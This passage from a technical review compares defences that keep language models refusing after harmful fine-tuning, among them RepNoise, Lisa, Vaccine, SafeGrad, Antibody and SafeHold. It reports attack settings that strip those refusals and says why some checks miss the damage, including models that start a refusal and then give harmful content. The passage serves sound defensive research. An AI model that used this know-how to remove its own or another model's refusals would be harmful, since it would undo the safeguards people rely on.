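3. At each layer, compute the MMD between these activations and a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and average the results.
4. Apply the model's output layer to the activations at each depth, which gives a harmful loss for every layer. Average these losses and take the logarithm.
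5. Adjust the weights to lower the weighted total.

Alignment data and harmful data can have identical inputs, a difficulty that NTL does not face with digits. Noising the question would damage the model's ability to understand it, which the model needs in order to refuse. In step 2, RepNoise therefore acts only on the harmful answer.

NTL increases the MMD between source and target features to push them apart, whereas RepNoise decreases the MMD between harmful activations and noise to pull them together. The noise term has a limit because MMD cannot fall below zero, but the ascent term has no limit. Rosati and colleagues found that the ascent term could dominate the total, so they take its logarithm. An increase in harmful loss from 10 to 20 then counts as 0.69 instead of 10. Further increases always improve the objective under the logarithm, unlike under the cap in the original NTL.

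Training the defence on 10,000 pairs took just under two hours on four A40 GPUs, while an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. Paired data also takes more work to prepare. Rosati and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-Chat write the safe answers and checked them with a classifier. They report that defences trained without pairs were much more fragile.

### The information-theoretic argument

Let $X$ be harmful text, $Z$ the model's activations for it, and $Y$ the tokens that the model should predict. Rosati and colleagues aim to reduce $I(Z;Y)$, the information that the activations carry about the harmful continuation. They use a theorem from Wang and colleagues, which holds that raising the loss lowers $I(Z;Y)$. The original theorem assumes that every class is equally common, as in a balanced set of digits, but some tokens are much more common than others, so the theorem does not strictly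 cover language models.

Raising the loss may also leave $Z$ full of information about $X$, which later training could learn to use again. Because the model's predictions depend on the text only through the activations, the argument uses the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

If the activations were noise independent of the text, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero, and later layers could recover nothing about the text from them. The noise term is meant to bring the model closer to that state.

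However, MMD compares a whole batch of activations with a batch of noise, and a batch can look random while every activation in it remains informative. Suppose that four harmful texts always produce the values −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15 for some feature. Together they could look like a sample from a normal distribution, yet each value still identifies its text. A low MMD therefore does not prove that the information has been removed.

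To connect information with the attacker's effort, Rosati and colleagues use a formula adapted from a 2019 paper by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto. It approximates the probability that training will lead from the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$p \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta^*} e^{-\int_0^{t^*}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\,d\theta$$

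The first factor depends on how far the loss has to fall, and the second on the gradients along the possible paths. Rosati and colleagues argue that a higher harmful loss at release makes both factors smaller. As printed, however, the first factor grows with the initial loss. If the final loss is 0.5, raising the initial loss from 2 to 4 increases the factor from $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, to $e^{3.5}$, about 33. For the second factor, they claim that steeper gradients make the attack less likely to succeed. This is also doubtful, because in the one-parameter example used earlier for simulated attacks, the steep slope at $w=-4$ allowed a single step to undo the defence.

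The formula also leaves out the randomness of training and a term for how the gradients spread out. According to the paper, omitting the gradient term could matter a great deal. The derivation is best read as motivation for the method rather than a guarantee. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) themselves write in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no existing method for resisting training offers a theoretical guarantee.

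### Attacks on plain NTL and RepNoise

The main experiment used Llama-2-7b-Chat and harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. After each attack, a classifier estimated the probability that the model's answers to new questions were harmful. The table gives the average probability for attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 examples at two learning rates.

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 at 3e-5 | 10,000 at 3e-5 | 1,000 at 8e-5 | 10,000 at 8e-5 |
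|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More training on refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Raising harmful loss only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Plain NTL (adversarial loss) | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Plain NTL weakened the mildest attack, but against an attack with 10,000 examples at the same learning rate, it reduced the final score only from 0.74 to 0.70. At the higher learning rate, it gave no protection. Similarly, NTL delayed the attacker only briefly in the SOPHON paper's CIFAR10 test.

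A second experiment, on toxic text, gave similar results. The attacker trained the model for four passes over 351 toxic continuations from the DecodingTrust benchmark. At the lowest learning rate, the toxicity score was 0.00 with plain NTL and 0.40 with no defence. At the highest, it was 0.78 with plain NTL, 0.71 with no defence and 0.07 with RepNoise.

RepNoise did far better than the baseline, but the defender and the attacker used the same training examples, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for a defence. The final score of 0.12 is also more than double the original model's 0.05, so the model would fail the stricter test in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which sets the threshold at the original model's harmfulness. Grades from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini show a similar rise, from an average of 1.23 on a five-point scale for the original model to 1.81 for the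 attacked RepNoise model. The attacked undefended model averaged 4.27.

RepNoise needs both its noise term and its ascent term. Against 10,000 examples at the higher learning rate, removing the noise term raised the score from 0.12 to 0.71, and removing the ascent term raised it to 0.74. Against the mildest attack, noise without ascent gave a score of 0.77, worse than the 0.47 with no defence. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising alone may produce more compact representations, which are easier to learn from. Another possible explanation is that the activations came to look like noise while still identifying the text that produced them. Without the mask on shared tokens the score was 0.74, and without the layer-by-layer ascent it was 0.65.

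### Stronger attacks and fragile settings

An attacker could defeat RepNoise by raising the learning rate or training for longer. With 10,000 examples, raising the learning rate to 3e-4 brought the score to 0.74, as high as for an undefended model. At 8e-5, the attack succeeded after a second pass through the same examples. Under the immunisation conditions this is weak resistance, and the attacker needs little extra training time, since a second pass only doubles a 26-minute run.

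The defence also worked only within a narrow range of settings. The table shows the score after an attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8e-5 when one thing about the defence changes.

| Defence training | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| Published settings | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 4e-5 instead of 2e-5 | 0.74 |
| Two passes instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta$ ten times larger | 0.38 |
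| $\beta$ ten times smaller | 0.75 |
| 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and a defender has no reason to prefer one seed to another. In this test, the defence failed with two of the three seeds. However, the paper is inconsistent about seed 17, since another passage reports that the model trained with this seed withstood three passes at the same learning rate. The paper also leaves unclear which term is so sensitive to its weight. In the formula, $\beta$ is attached to the ascent term, but in the discussion of these results it is described as controlling the noise.

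Rosati and colleagues chose their settings by grid search and report the search results on this same attack. A developer who publishes a model can't tune the defence against a future attack, but could tune it against many simulated ones. RepNoise remains a common baseline, for example in *Gradient Immunity* (2026), and researchers have since tested it against a wider range of attacks.

RepNoise also worked on Llama-2-13b-Chat and on four Qwen 1.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a separate search for each family of models. None of the defended models scored above 0.12 after an attack, while the undefended versions reached at least 0.66 with 10,000 examples. Some of the lowest scores came from models that had stopped producing coherent text. By step 500 of harmful training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had begun to answer a question about stealing corn from the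 roadside by writing that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The 13-billion-parameter Llama model still gave sensible refusals to the same question after 1,000 steps.

RepNoise also depends on the model's existing safety alignment. It lowered the harmfulness score of the base version of Llama-2-7b, which has no such alignment, from 0.58 to 0.08, but an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate raised the score to 0.63.

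### Capability and harmless training

RepNoise barely changed capability scores. MMLU fell from 46 to 45 per cent, and the largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was 2 percentage points, on a set of school science questions. By this measure, RepNoise meets the stability condition much better than TAR, which lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score by about 10 points.

RepNoise also made the model less likely to answer safe questions in full, which the other benchmarks did not show. XSTest contains 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The original model answered 88.1 per cent of them in full, and the RepNoise model answered 71.4 per cent. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model helps but adds an objection. These rose from 4.0 to 17.3 per cent.

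To test trainability, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on five tasks that turn text into structured data, such as converting a description of a video game into a list of its properties. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. On the video game task, the original model improved from 0.19 to 0.83 and the RepNoise model from 0.20 to 0.83. The models' final scores on the other four tasks also differed by at most 0.01.

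They then attacked the models that had learned these tasks, using 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. After four of the tasks, the RepNoise model scored 0.08 or less. After the fifth, CACAPO, which draws on Dutch and English news, it scored 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without any harmless training first, so this task had partly weakened the defence. Rosati and colleagues note that further harmless training might undo the defence, which matters for an open-weight model because many people may fine-tune it in succession.

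Fine-tuning on harmless data alone could also weaken refusals. Rosati and colleagues repeated two of the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues, again with GPT-4 grading answers from 1 to 5, and concluded that RepNoise defends against both, but their figures only partly support this. After training on the ten examples of an obedient assistant, the undefended model scored 4.2 and the RepNoise model 3.4, which is still far from safe. After training on Alpaca, the RepNoise model did worse than the undefended one. Its score rose from 1.16 to 2.13, while the undefended model's rose from 1.02 to 1.68.

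### Harm that the defence had not covered

BeaverTails sorts its questions into 14 categories of harm. Rosati and colleagues withheld five, including violence and privacy, from the defence and then attacked with 1,000 examples from the withheld categories. At the highest learning rate, the RepNoise models scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and the undefended models between 0.74 and 0.80. In another test, they trained the defence on 5,000 randomly chosen examples and attacked with 5,000 others. The scores were 0.10 with RepNoise and 0.74 without it.

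These results show that the defender doesn't need the attacker's exact examples. But all the categories come from one collection, in which a single model, Alpaca-7b, wrote the harmful answers. The withheld examples may therefore have resembled the rest in style even when their subject was new.

The defence failed when the attack used data from a different dataset. Rosati and colleagues trained a model with RepNoise on BeaverTails, then attacked it with 25 passes over 100 HEX-PHI requests paired with complying answers. HEX-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used to test their attacks. The score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the same attack used 100 BeaverTails examples. The HEX-PHI answers came from a Llama model that had itself learned to comply from BeaverTails, so a fairly small change in the requests seems to have been enough to defeat the defence.

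Adding the other 230 HEX-PHI requests to the defence reduced the score to 0.01. A defender can therefore repair such a gap, but only if they find it before release, and an attacker can look for others.

Results were mixed when the attack data differed more in subject from the defence data. At the lowest learning rate, a model defended with BeaverTails was easier to train on toxic text than an undefended one, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.40. A model defended with toxic text resisted BeaverTails well at that rate, scoring 0.05, but scored 0.64 at the highest rate. The experiments did not include attacks using reinforcement learning or preference methods such as DPO.

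### Where in the network the defence acts

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's advantage to depth, meaning that it changes representations throughout the network. They compared the weights of each defended model with those of a model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. For plain NTL, the largest differences were in the last layers, while for RepNoise they were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues had predicted a similar weakness for the plain objective, but in an image network's classifier rather than a language model's last layers.

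To test whether depth matters, the researchers froze some of the model's 32 layers while training the defence, then attacked the whole model as usual.

| Layers frozen during defence | 1,000 at 3e-5 | 10,000 at 3e-5 | 1,000 at 6e-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

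The defence did nothing when the earliest layers were frozen, which is good evidence that RepNoise has to change them. The other rows are harder to interpret. Freezing only the last layer ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include the last, did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, because a different random seed can make the defence fail.

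The evidence from token probabilities is weaker. Rosati and colleagues applied the output layer at each depth of the network. They found that plain NTL made harmful answers less likely mainly near the end of the network, while RepNoise did so about equally at every layer. But RepNoise's ascent term trains the model to do this, so the result shows that training met its objective, not whether the underlying information is gone.

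As a more independent check, Rosati and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to tell harmful answers from safe ones at each layer. They used 15,000 questions and answers from BeaverTails. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the probes any more accurate on the undefended model, which suggests that the attack uses information the model already has. This supports the view that safety alignment leaves harmful abilities in place.

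For RepNoise, the probe results depend on $\beta$. With $\beta = 4$, the probes were significantly less accurate than on the original model, as the theory predicts. With $\beta = 0.001$, the setting used for the main results, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could be due to chance. Yet the model with $\beta = 0.001$ was much more resistant, scoring 0.12 after the attack with 10,000 examples at 8e-5, compared with 0.65 for the model with $\beta = 4$. The loss of information that these probes can detect therefore does not explain why RepNoise works. The probes may miss the information that matters to an attacker, because recognising harm is a different ability from producing it, and a model needs to recognise harm in order to refuse.

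## Protecting refusals while a provider runs the fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

An attacker who holds a model's weights can defeat RepNoise by raising the learning rate or making a second pass through the data. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can set the learning rate and the number of passes itself. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, it can also inspect the data, mix in alignment data, alter each weight update, and test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

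### Removing harmful examples

The simplest precaution is to filter the customer's data. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried this with the BeaverTails moderation model, which misses 7.71 per cent of harmful examples. If a customer uploads 5,000 examples and 80 per cent are harmful, about 308 harmful ones get through, alongside at most 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly a quarter of the remaining data is still harmful.

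The table shows harmful scores in per cent after fine-tuning on SST2. Lisa, the paper's own defence, changes the training instead of the data.

| Harmful share of data | No defence | Filter | Lisa | Filter and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.2 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 34.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |
| 80% | 45.4 | 43.2 | 40.8 | 35.5 |

A model that trained only on alignment data scored 33.8 per cent, so the filter and Lisa together prevented nearly all of the damage. However, the test favours filtering because the same moderation model graded the answers. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmless-looking examples of an obedient assistant removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a filter of this kind would let those examples through.

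### Refusals that tolerate shifted activations

Vaccine prepares the model before any customer's data arrive. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations for alignment data, and that the shift grows with the harmful share. They suspected that this drift was what broke the refusals. Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed:

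$$\min_w\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are alignment data, and $f_{w,\epsilon}$ is the model with a perturbation $\epsilon_l$ added to the output $e_l$ of each layer $l$. The limit $\rho$ applies to all layers together.

Each training step runs the model twice. The first run finds the perturbation that raises the loss fastest:

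$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L},\dots,\nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L})\rVert}$$

With two layers of one activation each, gradients of 3 and 4, and $\rho = 1$, the perturbations are 0.6 and 0.8. The second run adds them and updates the weights to lower the loss despite them. This doubles the time per step for Llama2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but the provider incurs the extra time only once, not for every customer.

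The direction of the perturbation matters. With $\rho = 2$, Vaccine had a harmful score of 49.0 per cent and an SST2 accuracy of 93.6 per cent. Random noise that lowered the harmful score to 53.6 per cent also cut accuracy to 69.6 per cent.

In the main test, customers supplied 1,000 SST2 examples. When 5 per cent were harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8 per cent. When 20 per cent were harmful, it lowered the score only from 60.0 to 56.6 per cent. The Vaccine model had scored 43.8 per cent before any customer fine-tuned it, so the smaller attack did no measurable damage. But that model was already giving harmful answers to more than two in five harmful requests, so it was not well aligned, and the result is weak evidence of how Vaccine would protect strong refusals.

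### Alternating the customer's data with alignment data

Lisa builds on a simpler scheme that alternates between steps of training on alignment data and steps on the customer's data. The simpler scheme works poorly when the provider saves computation by giving alignment only a few steps. The harmful score was 37.3 per cent when 900 of every 1,000 steps used alignment data, and 48.4 per cent when only 100 did.

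Huang and colleagues found that in the second case the weights moved a long way in each phase, and they added a penalty on that movement:

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each phase starts from the weights that the other produced. In practice, each phase runs for a fixed number of steps and stops before reaching its minimum.

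Suppose a model has one weight, an alignment loss of $w^2/2$ and a loss on the customer's data of $(w-10)^2/2$. Without the penalty, minimising each loss fully in turn would move the weight back and forth between 0 and 10, and training would end at 10, where the alignment loss is 50. With $\rho = 1$, the weight eventually alternates between 3.33 and 6.67. With $\rho = 3$, it alternates between 4.29 and 5.71. As $\rho$ grows, both values approach 5, which minimises the sum of the two losses.

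Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough $\rho$, Lisa converges to a point where the gradients of the two losses cancel. The customer's harmful examples help determine where this compromise lies. The proof does not establish how safe the model is at that point.

They also tested each part of Lisa separately on Llama2-7B, with 5,000 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful.

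| Training | Harmful score | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.6 | 95.0 |
| Alternation only | 49.0 | 95.2 |
| Penalty only | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| Lisa | 40.2 | 94.8 |

Most of the protection comes from the penalty, which keeps the weights close to those of the aligned model. The alternation removes some of that protection but restores most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy can fall further on harder tasks. On GSM8K, Lisa reduced Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 per cent and its accuracy from 22.1 to 17.9 per cent.

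### Removing the part of an update that weakens refusals

Lisa's protection weakens as the share of harmful data rises. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, attribute this to conflict between the gradient from the customer's data and the gradient from alignment data. They measured a cosine similarity between the two of 0.02 when the customer's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. A negative value means that a small step to reduce one loss increases the other.

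When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the component of the customer's gradient that opposes the alignment gradient:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{align}}$$

It then updates the weights with $g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$, where $\rho$ is now the weight on alignment.

If a customer's gradient is $(1,-1)$ and the alignment gradient is $(0,1)$, their dot product is −1 and the squared length of the alignment gradient is 1, so the corrected gradient is $(1,-1) + (0,1) = (1,0)$. Training still updates the first parameter for the customer's task, but the customer's data no longer move the second in the direction that weakens refusals. With $\rho = 1$, the combined gradient is $(1,1)$, and a small step lowers the alignment loss.

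Adding the two original gradients would give $(1,0)$, which leaves the alignment loss unchanged. The projection helps more when the gradients conflict more strongly. If the customer's gradient were $(1,-3)$, the sum would be $(1,-2)$ and the alignment loss would rise, whereas SafeGrad would still give $(1,1)$.

The calculation holds only for small steps and for the alignment examples in the current batch. Yi and colleagues also trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It uses a separate step size for each weight, so the actual change in the weights may not be at right angles to the alignment gradient.

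Their alignment loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original aligned model, $\theta_0$, and those of the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{align}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This loss compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it carries more information than a single refusal. With ten alignment examples, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 4.6 per cent with this loss and 31.5 per cent with the ordinary one.

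The main test used Gemma-3-4B, 1,000 SST2 examples and 100 alignment examples. SafeInstr mixes alignment data into the customer's data. PTST leaves out the provider's safety instructions during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model. The percentage columns show the harmful score at each share of harmful data.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | Average SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
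| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's average harmful scores were also low on Llama-3-8B (2.9 per cent) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8 per cent). But the harmful examples, the alignment data and the test requests all came from versions of BeaverTails, so the results don't show whether the alignment gradient would protect refusals of other kinds of harm. SafeGrad also used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, and the provider would have this overhead for every customer. With the ordinary alignment loss, it used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and the harmful score was 11.7 per cent when 20 per cent of the examples were harmful.

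### Giving harmful examples less weight

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, change both the alignment and the customer's fine-tuning. In the alignment stage, they look for weights around which the harmful loss is flat. They define its sharpness as the largest fall that an attacker could achieve by moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

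In the one-parameter example used earlier for simulated attacks, with $\rho = 1$, the sharpness is 3.5 at $w=-4$ and about 0.08 at $w=5$. Antibody estimates the minimum with one gradient step, as Booster does. Unlike Booster, it adjusts the weight on the penalty at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\}$$

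Here $a_t$ is the minimum progress required on sharpness. If the alignment gradient already achieves it, $\lambda_t$ is zero. The full alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pert}}$ is the model after one simulated step of harmful training. The last term trains the model to keep refusing after that step.

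During the customer's fine-tuning, Antibody weights the examples in each batch. For a request $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a stock refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

An aligned model should prefer the refusal when the request is harmful. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. If a batch contains a harmless example with $r = 2$ and a harmful one with $r = -2$, and $\tau = 1$, their weights are 0.982 and 0.018.

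The weights in a batch always sum to one, so if both examples were harmful and had the same score, each would get a weight of 0.5 and the batch would train the model at full strength. The scheme therefore needs harmless examples in most batches. The published tests only cover harmful shares of up to 25 per cent.

The next table gives harmful scores and task accuracy for Llama-2-7B when 20 per cent of the customer's data were harmful. In the AGNEWS task, the model sorts news by topic.

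| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.3, 92.7 | 34.6, 85.4 | 23.9, 10.9 | 39.5, 61.4 |
| Vaccine | 44.2, 91.7 | 39.7, 82.4 | 23.6, 11.7 | 55.9, 54.3 |
| Lisa | 22.9, 92.5 | 20.9, 84.5 | 5.9, 9.2 | 11.4, 57.6 |
| Booster | 14.3, 92.6 | 15.9, 86.7 | 9.1, 16.3 | 36.9, 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5, 93.6 | 1.2, 87.3 | 1.2, 15.1 | 24.2, 58.1 |

Vaccine did worse than ordinary training on three of the four tasks, which casts doubt on its modest advantage in the original paper. Antibody had the lowest harmful score on every task except AlpacaEval, where Lisa's was less than half of Antibody's. Nguyen and colleagues base their method partly on an argument that training on harmless examples has little effect on refusals if they are unlike harmful requests. AlpacaEval's general requests probably resemble harmful requests more than school mathematics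 does, so Antibody's weak result there fits the argument. But the AlpacaEval test also used 100 passes through the data instead of 20, and a single run instead of three.

### Refusals in code generation

All of these tests mixed harmful examples into a customer's ordinary task and used a learning rate of 1e-5. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied a harsher case. They fine-tuned five models that can write code on 300 harmful examples and nothing else, for two passes at a learning rate of 2e-4. They then tested the models with malicious-code requests from three benchmarks.

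Qwen2.5-Coder-7B became more compliant after training on general harmful data, which was not specific to code, than after training on either of two collections about cyberattacks. After training on the general data, it answered between 91.6 and 98.5 per cent of the malicious requests on the three benchmarks. A provider therefore can't assume that harmful data on one subject will weaken refusals only on that subject. The comparison covers one model and one general collection, so the style of the answers may have mattered as much as their subject.

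Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the loss on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

Both terms use the same eight harmful requests, which the provider chooses in advance. The anchoring term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$ is the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the answer. The path term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$ is the ordinary loss on every token of a fixed two-sentence refusal. The default weights are $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\lambda_c = 1$.

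The comparison includes three defences that work in other ways. SBR keeps the activations just before the output close to those of the aligned model. SafeMERGE blends selected layers with the aligned model's weights after fine-tuning. Buffer-and-Reinforce absorbs harmful updates in a temporary module during fine-tuning, then adds a separately trained refusal module. The table shows averages over the five models. HumanEval measures the percentage of programming problems that a model solves.

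| Defence | Malicious requests answered | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, not fine-tuned | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| None | 95.1 | 38.2 |
| Vaccine | 93.9 | 35.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 82.8 | 34.5 |
| SBR | 73.1 | 36.8 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Lisa | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| SafeHold | 23.1 | 48.4 |

After fine-tuning with SafeHold, the models refused more malicious requests than they had before. SafeHold needed both its anchoring term and its path term. The models answered 71.9 per cent of malicious requests with anchoring alone and 43.3 per cent with the path term alone. They answered 61.7 per cent when Tian and colleagues kept the anchoring but trained only the first token of the refusal.

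The result depends heavily on the weight $\lambda_c$. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, halving it raises the share of requests answered from 23.1 to about 48.5 per cent, and doubling it raises the share to about 37.6 per cent. Since these are the benchmarks on which the default looks best, a provider with different models or data might not do as well. It is also hard to explain why the undefended baseline models refused 59 per cent of the safe requests in XSTest after training to comply with harmful ones. Because the submissions contained no harmless task, the main results do not show how well a customer's model would learn one under SafeHold.

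### Testing the finished model

A provider can withhold a model that fails a safety test, but some obvious checks, such as accuracy on the customer's task, miss the damage. In tests by Huang and colleagues, an ordinarily aligned model's SST2 accuracy stayed between 94.2 and 94.8 per cent whether harmful examples made up none of the customer's data or 20 per cent of it.

Checking whether a model still recognises harm also fails to show whether it will refuse. Tian and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three models before and after harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, probes in the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet these models answered at least 97 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark.

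Checking how an answer begins is also not enough to show that it is safe. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on examples about cyberattacks, Tian and colleagues grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 requests, but in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then gave harmful content. A search for stock refusal phrases would have counted these answers as safe. A useful test has to grade complete answers and cover harms unrelated to the customer's field.

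### Preserving refusals and restricting transfer

Vaccine, Lisa, SafeGrad and SafeHold preserve or reinforce behaviour on alignment data. Their protective terms use only refusals or the aligned model's own predictions, so they do not directly restrict transfer as NTL does, and they leave the model's ability to learn from harmful data largely unchanged. Filtering doesn't change the model.

Antibody is closer to non-fine-tunable learning, because it shares the same goal and trains on harmful data during alignment. But it flattens the harmful loss instead of raising it, and relies on the alignment loss to keep the harmful loss high.

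The distinction matters if the weights leave the provider's control. An attacker who trains the model themselves can omit Lisa, SafeGrad, SafeHold or Antibody's weighting of examples, but the effects of Vaccine and Antibody's alignment stage remain in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody's flatness term alone, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K data with a 20 per cent harmful share. The harmful score was 13.0 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent with no defence and 1.2 per cent with all of Antibody. That test still used the provider's low learning rate. Even with the complete method, the harmful score began to climb significantly at 1e-4, ten times that rate.

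## Alignment data as source and harmful data as target, 2025

In February 2025, Hong and colleagues released the survey that connected non-transferable learning (NTL) with harmful fine-tuning, and the IJCAI conference published it later that year. Most of the survey is about images, but one paragraph is about language models. In it, they describe existing defences against harmful fine-tuning as variants of the NTL objective, because these defences limit transfer from harmless queries to harmful ones. They also propose that every existing NTL method could serve as such a defence, with alignment data as the source domain and harmful data as the target domain.

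The preprint cites the defences Booster, RepNoise and Vaccine in support. The published version omits Vaccine, but its reference list is much shorter, so the omission may just be to save space.

### Which defences fit the description

RepNoise fits NTL well because its loss contains the general NTL objective plus a noise term. Booster fits less closely. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SST2 did not lower a model's harmful loss, but fine-tuning on harmful data lowered it sharply, even on harmful examples outside the training set. They therefore designed Booster to slow this fall. A model that is already good at predicting answers that comply with harmful requests could satisfy Booster's penalty, whereas NTL requires poor performance on the target.

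Vaccine does not fit this scheme, because it uses no harmful data and has no target term. It resembles source-only NTL in working with altered versions of the source data, but it trains a model to keep refusing when its activations change, whereas source-only NTL trains a model to fail on the altered data.

The claim that every NTL method could be used is also too broad. ArchLock, one of the methods in the survey, searches for a network architecture that transfers badly, so a developer can't apply it to an existing language model. Of the 11 papers in the survey's comparison of methods, only the one on UNTL deals with text, and UNTL is a classifier.

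### Harmless and harmful requests

The survey's two claims rely on different pairs of domains. Harmless and harmful queries differ in their inputs, as two digit datasets do, but alignment data and harmful data can contain exactly the same requests and differ only in the answers.

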